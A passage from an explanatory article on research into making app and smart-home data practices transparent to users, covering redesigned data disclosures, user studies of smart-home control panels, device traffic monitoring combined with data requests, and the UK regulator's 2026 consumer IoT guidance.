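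The fourth step is to put related data back together. The researchers drew each route on a map, graphed the runner's pace, converted timestamps to ordinary dates and added short notes on how the app used the data. They arranged the results as web pages with sections for the account, activities and advertising profile. In the last step, a company would put the disclosure into use, let people download a copy and keep revising it as the app and the law changed.

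The researchers tested their pages on 123 people in the UK, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person also tried a control version, which presented the same information in the form real companies had used. Participants had to find the date the user had accepted the terms of service, the length of a particular run and the reason for an advert. Half started with the researchers' pages and the rest with the control version.

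Almost everyone (98%) preferred the redesign. Counting only the version each person saw first, the redesign had a median usability score of 80 out of 100, compared with 32.5 for the control. On this scale, an average of about 36 is poor and about 71 is good. Even people who described themselves as advanced or expert users gave the control a median of 43.75. The median participant answered all three questions with the redesign and felt very certain of each answer. With the control, the median participant answered two questions and felt very certain of only one answer.

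Raw files are a weak baseline for comparison, as the researchers more or less acknowledged. They also reported how confident participants felt in their answers, not how many answers were right. The participants looked at an imaginary person's data, so the test cannot show how much effort people would put into reading their own.

When participants ranked eight possible reasons for wanting a disclosure, 64% put checking that a company held no unwanted data in their top three, and 50% included concern about the company or distrust of it. Only 14% included moving their data to another service, the purpose machine-readable files suit best. Some participants were unsettled by how much the app had guessed, and one wrote, "I'm not getting an Apple Watch for sure".

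### What smart-home users want to know

A disclosure covers one company, but a smart home may combine devices and online services from many. In *A Room With an Overview*, Norval and Singh involved users in the design from the start, because most earlier researchers had only asked them to judge a finished design.

They first surveyed 126 people on Mechanical Turk. Most respondents considered two of four situations: a voice assistant that might be recording too much, windows that opened on a cold night, a fridge that shared shopping habits with advertisers, and a front door that would not lock. Over 80% were at least somewhat concerned about how smart devices operate, and a similar share wanted to know more.

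They wanted different information for different problems. For the windows and the lock, nearly half asked which source of data had caused the behaviour. For the fridge, 54% wanted to know what information it had sent out of the home, and 35% wanted to know who could see it. Many wanted automatic alerts when a sensor gave odd readings. Some suggested questioning the voice assistant, which Norval and Singh had explored in a 2019 paper on using voice assistants to search a smart home's logs and provenance records.

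Norval and Singh then held two two-hour workshops, one with five people from the survey and the other with six computer science undergraduates. The groups wrote 55 requirements, which the researchers sorted into nine categories. Five categories were about transparency. Users should be able to oversee what the home is doing, explore its data and investigate problems. The system should also notify them of anything unusual and present information in a usable way. The other four were control, safety, security and engagement.

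Each group also designed screens for a tablet or wall panel and used them to solve two mysteries. In one, a light bulb flashed and changed colour because someone overseas was controlling it. In the other, gardening adverts appeared on the TV soon after the owner installed a doorbell camera overlooking the garden. The advertisers had used the owner's viewing history and online shopping, not the doorbell camera.

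The groups did not see each other's work, but their designs had seven elements in common:

- a status indicator on the home screen
- a list of devices
- a list of rooms
- privacy settings
- system logs
- records of connections
- a page showing what advertisers had inferred about the user

Norval and Singh took the overlap as a sign that the elements might be useful more widely. Some of the overlap probably came from the exercise, since both groups worked on the same two mysteries and a researcher told them what their logs would show.

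For the third study, the researchers merged the two designs and showed the resulting screens to 56 new people. The average usability score was 72.1, just above the usual mark for "good". This time they also checked the answers, and found that 91% correctly explained the adverts but only 66% worked out that the bulb had a security problem. Most of the others gave a general explanation, such as a technical fault.

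People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Nineteen of the 56 misdiagnosed the bulb, but only six of the whole group said they were not at all confident. So at least 13 people were somewhat or extremely confident in a wrong diagnosis. Norval and Singh warned that a transparency tool could give people false confidence. Their result is also a reason for caution about the earlier test, which relied on how certain people felt.

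The 56 participants also divided 100 points among the five transparency categories. Notifications received the most, averaging 24.1, and exploring the least, averaging 15.1. Norval and Singh reported no statistically significant differences and concluded that all five mattered about equally. But given how much individual answers varied, a nine-point gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance among 56 people. The form also started with 20 points in each category, which may have pulled the averages together. People seem to care more about being notified when something is wrong in the house than about browsing its data.

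The samples leave out many of the people who might need help most. In the first survey, 94% already had smart devices, 45% claimed advanced or expert technical knowledge, and nobody was 60 or over. The last study had one participant of that age. Norval's doctoral research on older users suggests that this gap is significant. Norval and Singh acknowledged that their participants were "fairly 'techy'" and called for tests with other groups and with real devices. *SoK* (2025), a review of 117 academic papers on protecting privacy in smart homes, found that research in the field focuses on technical novelty and includes little testing in actual use.

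### Checking what devices send

Even a well-designed control panel is limited by the information that companies supply to it. For the ICO-funded study *Data rights in the consumer Internet of Things*, Hudig and colleagues looked for that information by monitoring what household devices transmitted and by using their rights under data protection law.

Each method can reveal what the other misses. Monitoring can show which servers a device contacts, how often, and how much data it sends, without the manufacturer's help. But encryption usually hides the content, and an outsider cannot see what happens to the data after it arrives. A data request can reveal both if the company answers fully. If a device regularly contacts an advertising firm that the company left out of its answer, the owner can ask the company or the regulator specifically about that firm.

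Hudig, Norval and Singh described how these products handle data as largely opaque and called for more attention to individual rights. They thanked Anna Maria Mandalari, Hamed Haddadi and Reuben Binns for their advice. All three later joined Hudig as co-authors of *Rights Out of Sight*, which again examined companies' data practices and the gaps in their disclosures. Hudig and colleagues presented it in 2025 at FAccT, where *Disclosure by Design* had also appeared.

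A data request can also fail because the company cannot tell which data belongs to the person asking. *Reclaiming data*, a 2018 paper listed in the University of Aberdeen's *Dr Christopher Norval*, is about overcoming this barrier in apps. The regulator, the ICO, advises in *How do we help people exercise their rights?* that a company need not collect extra information just to answer requests. But if it cannot identify someone, it must explain this and let them provide more details. People may therefore have to give a company more personal data to find out what it already has.

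### Standards, small firms and the regulator

Companies that want to be more open still need to know what to build. In March 2022, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers published IEEE 7001, one of the first standards specifically about the transparency of autonomous systems. Such standards set measurable levels of transparency, so an assessor can check whether a product reaches them. *Mind The Gap*, which Norval wrote with Schor and others, is about how designers and standards approach transparency for users. A standard could easily miss the problem found in the light bulb test, where the screens contained the necessary information but a third of the participants still drew the wrong conclusion.

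Small firms may find all this harder because they are less likely than large ones to employ specialist designers or lawyers. In *Data protection and tech startups* (2021), Norval, Janssen, Cobbe and Singh called for these companies to receive more support and more scrutiny.

Manufacturers of any size can now consult the ICO's *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services*. The regulator published a draft in June 2025 and the final version on 11 June 2026. It covers when to give people privacy information, how to present it on different kinds of product and what to do when several people share a device. It also covers people's rights to see, correct and erase their data.

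The ICO's approach has something in common with Norval's. According to the ICO's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025), the draft guidance drew on research with a citizens' jury and gave visual examples for small and large screens, phones and voice interfaces. The ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) adds that the final guidance covers the tools people need to exercise their rights.

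According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, the ICO expects products to collect only the data they need to function and to have protective settings by default, much as Norval had recommended for social networking sites. Companies should explain how they use data in plain language and when it matters. They should ask for a clear opt-in and make withdrawing consent just as easy. The ICO even supports "positive friction", which means slowing people down so they think before they agree. Lewis Silkin notes that none of this is entirely new law, but the guidance is more detailed than anything the ICO had previously published on these devices.

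### Information without power

A serious objection to all this work is that few people will study the disclosures for every device they own, however good the design. The average American household has eleven connected devices, according to a survey that Norval and Singh cite. People who do study the disclosures may find that they can only accept what the company does or stop using the product, while the company can say that it told everyone. Several of Norval and Singh's respondents said they would restrict their use of the device or do without it. Someone who shares a flat with the owner of a smart speaker may not have even that choice.

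The objection is old, and Norval and colleagues themselves cite a 2014 book by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider subtitled *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. There is also evidence that companies often fail to provide the information. Bowyer et al. (2022) found that non-compliance and poor-quality responses hampered the GDPR's aim of giving people control over their data.

Norval and his co-authors accept that transparency does not produce accountability by itself, but they argue that other people can use the information too. A campaign group can compare many disclosures and publicise the worst. Regulators can use them as evidence, demand better ones and punish companies that refuse. Trade associations can write codes of conduct for their members. One person who reads a disclosure carefully and complains may help thousands who never look at theirs.

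This is a good reason to improve disclosures, but like audit records, they are useful only if someone acts on them. It also suggests that disclosures should not be the main protection. Limiting what a device may collect protects even people who never read disclosures. A personal data store goes further by keeping the data under the user's control, so that companies have to go to the store to use it. Norval co-wrote *Decentralized data processing*, a 2020 paper on how the GDPR applies to these stores.

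In a survey of 2,080 UK adults for the ICO's *Think your smart toaster is just making toast?* (2026), 97% owned a smart device but only 14% clearly understood how their devices collected and used their data. Andrew Laughlin of the consumer group Which? welcomed the new guidance but said it was not enough without consequences for companies that ignore the rules. The ICO has promised to act against companies that do not give people clear choices. Its next subject is connected TVs, which are in 70% of UK households. It said it would check during 2026 whether their makers were open about viewing data and obtained genuine consent.
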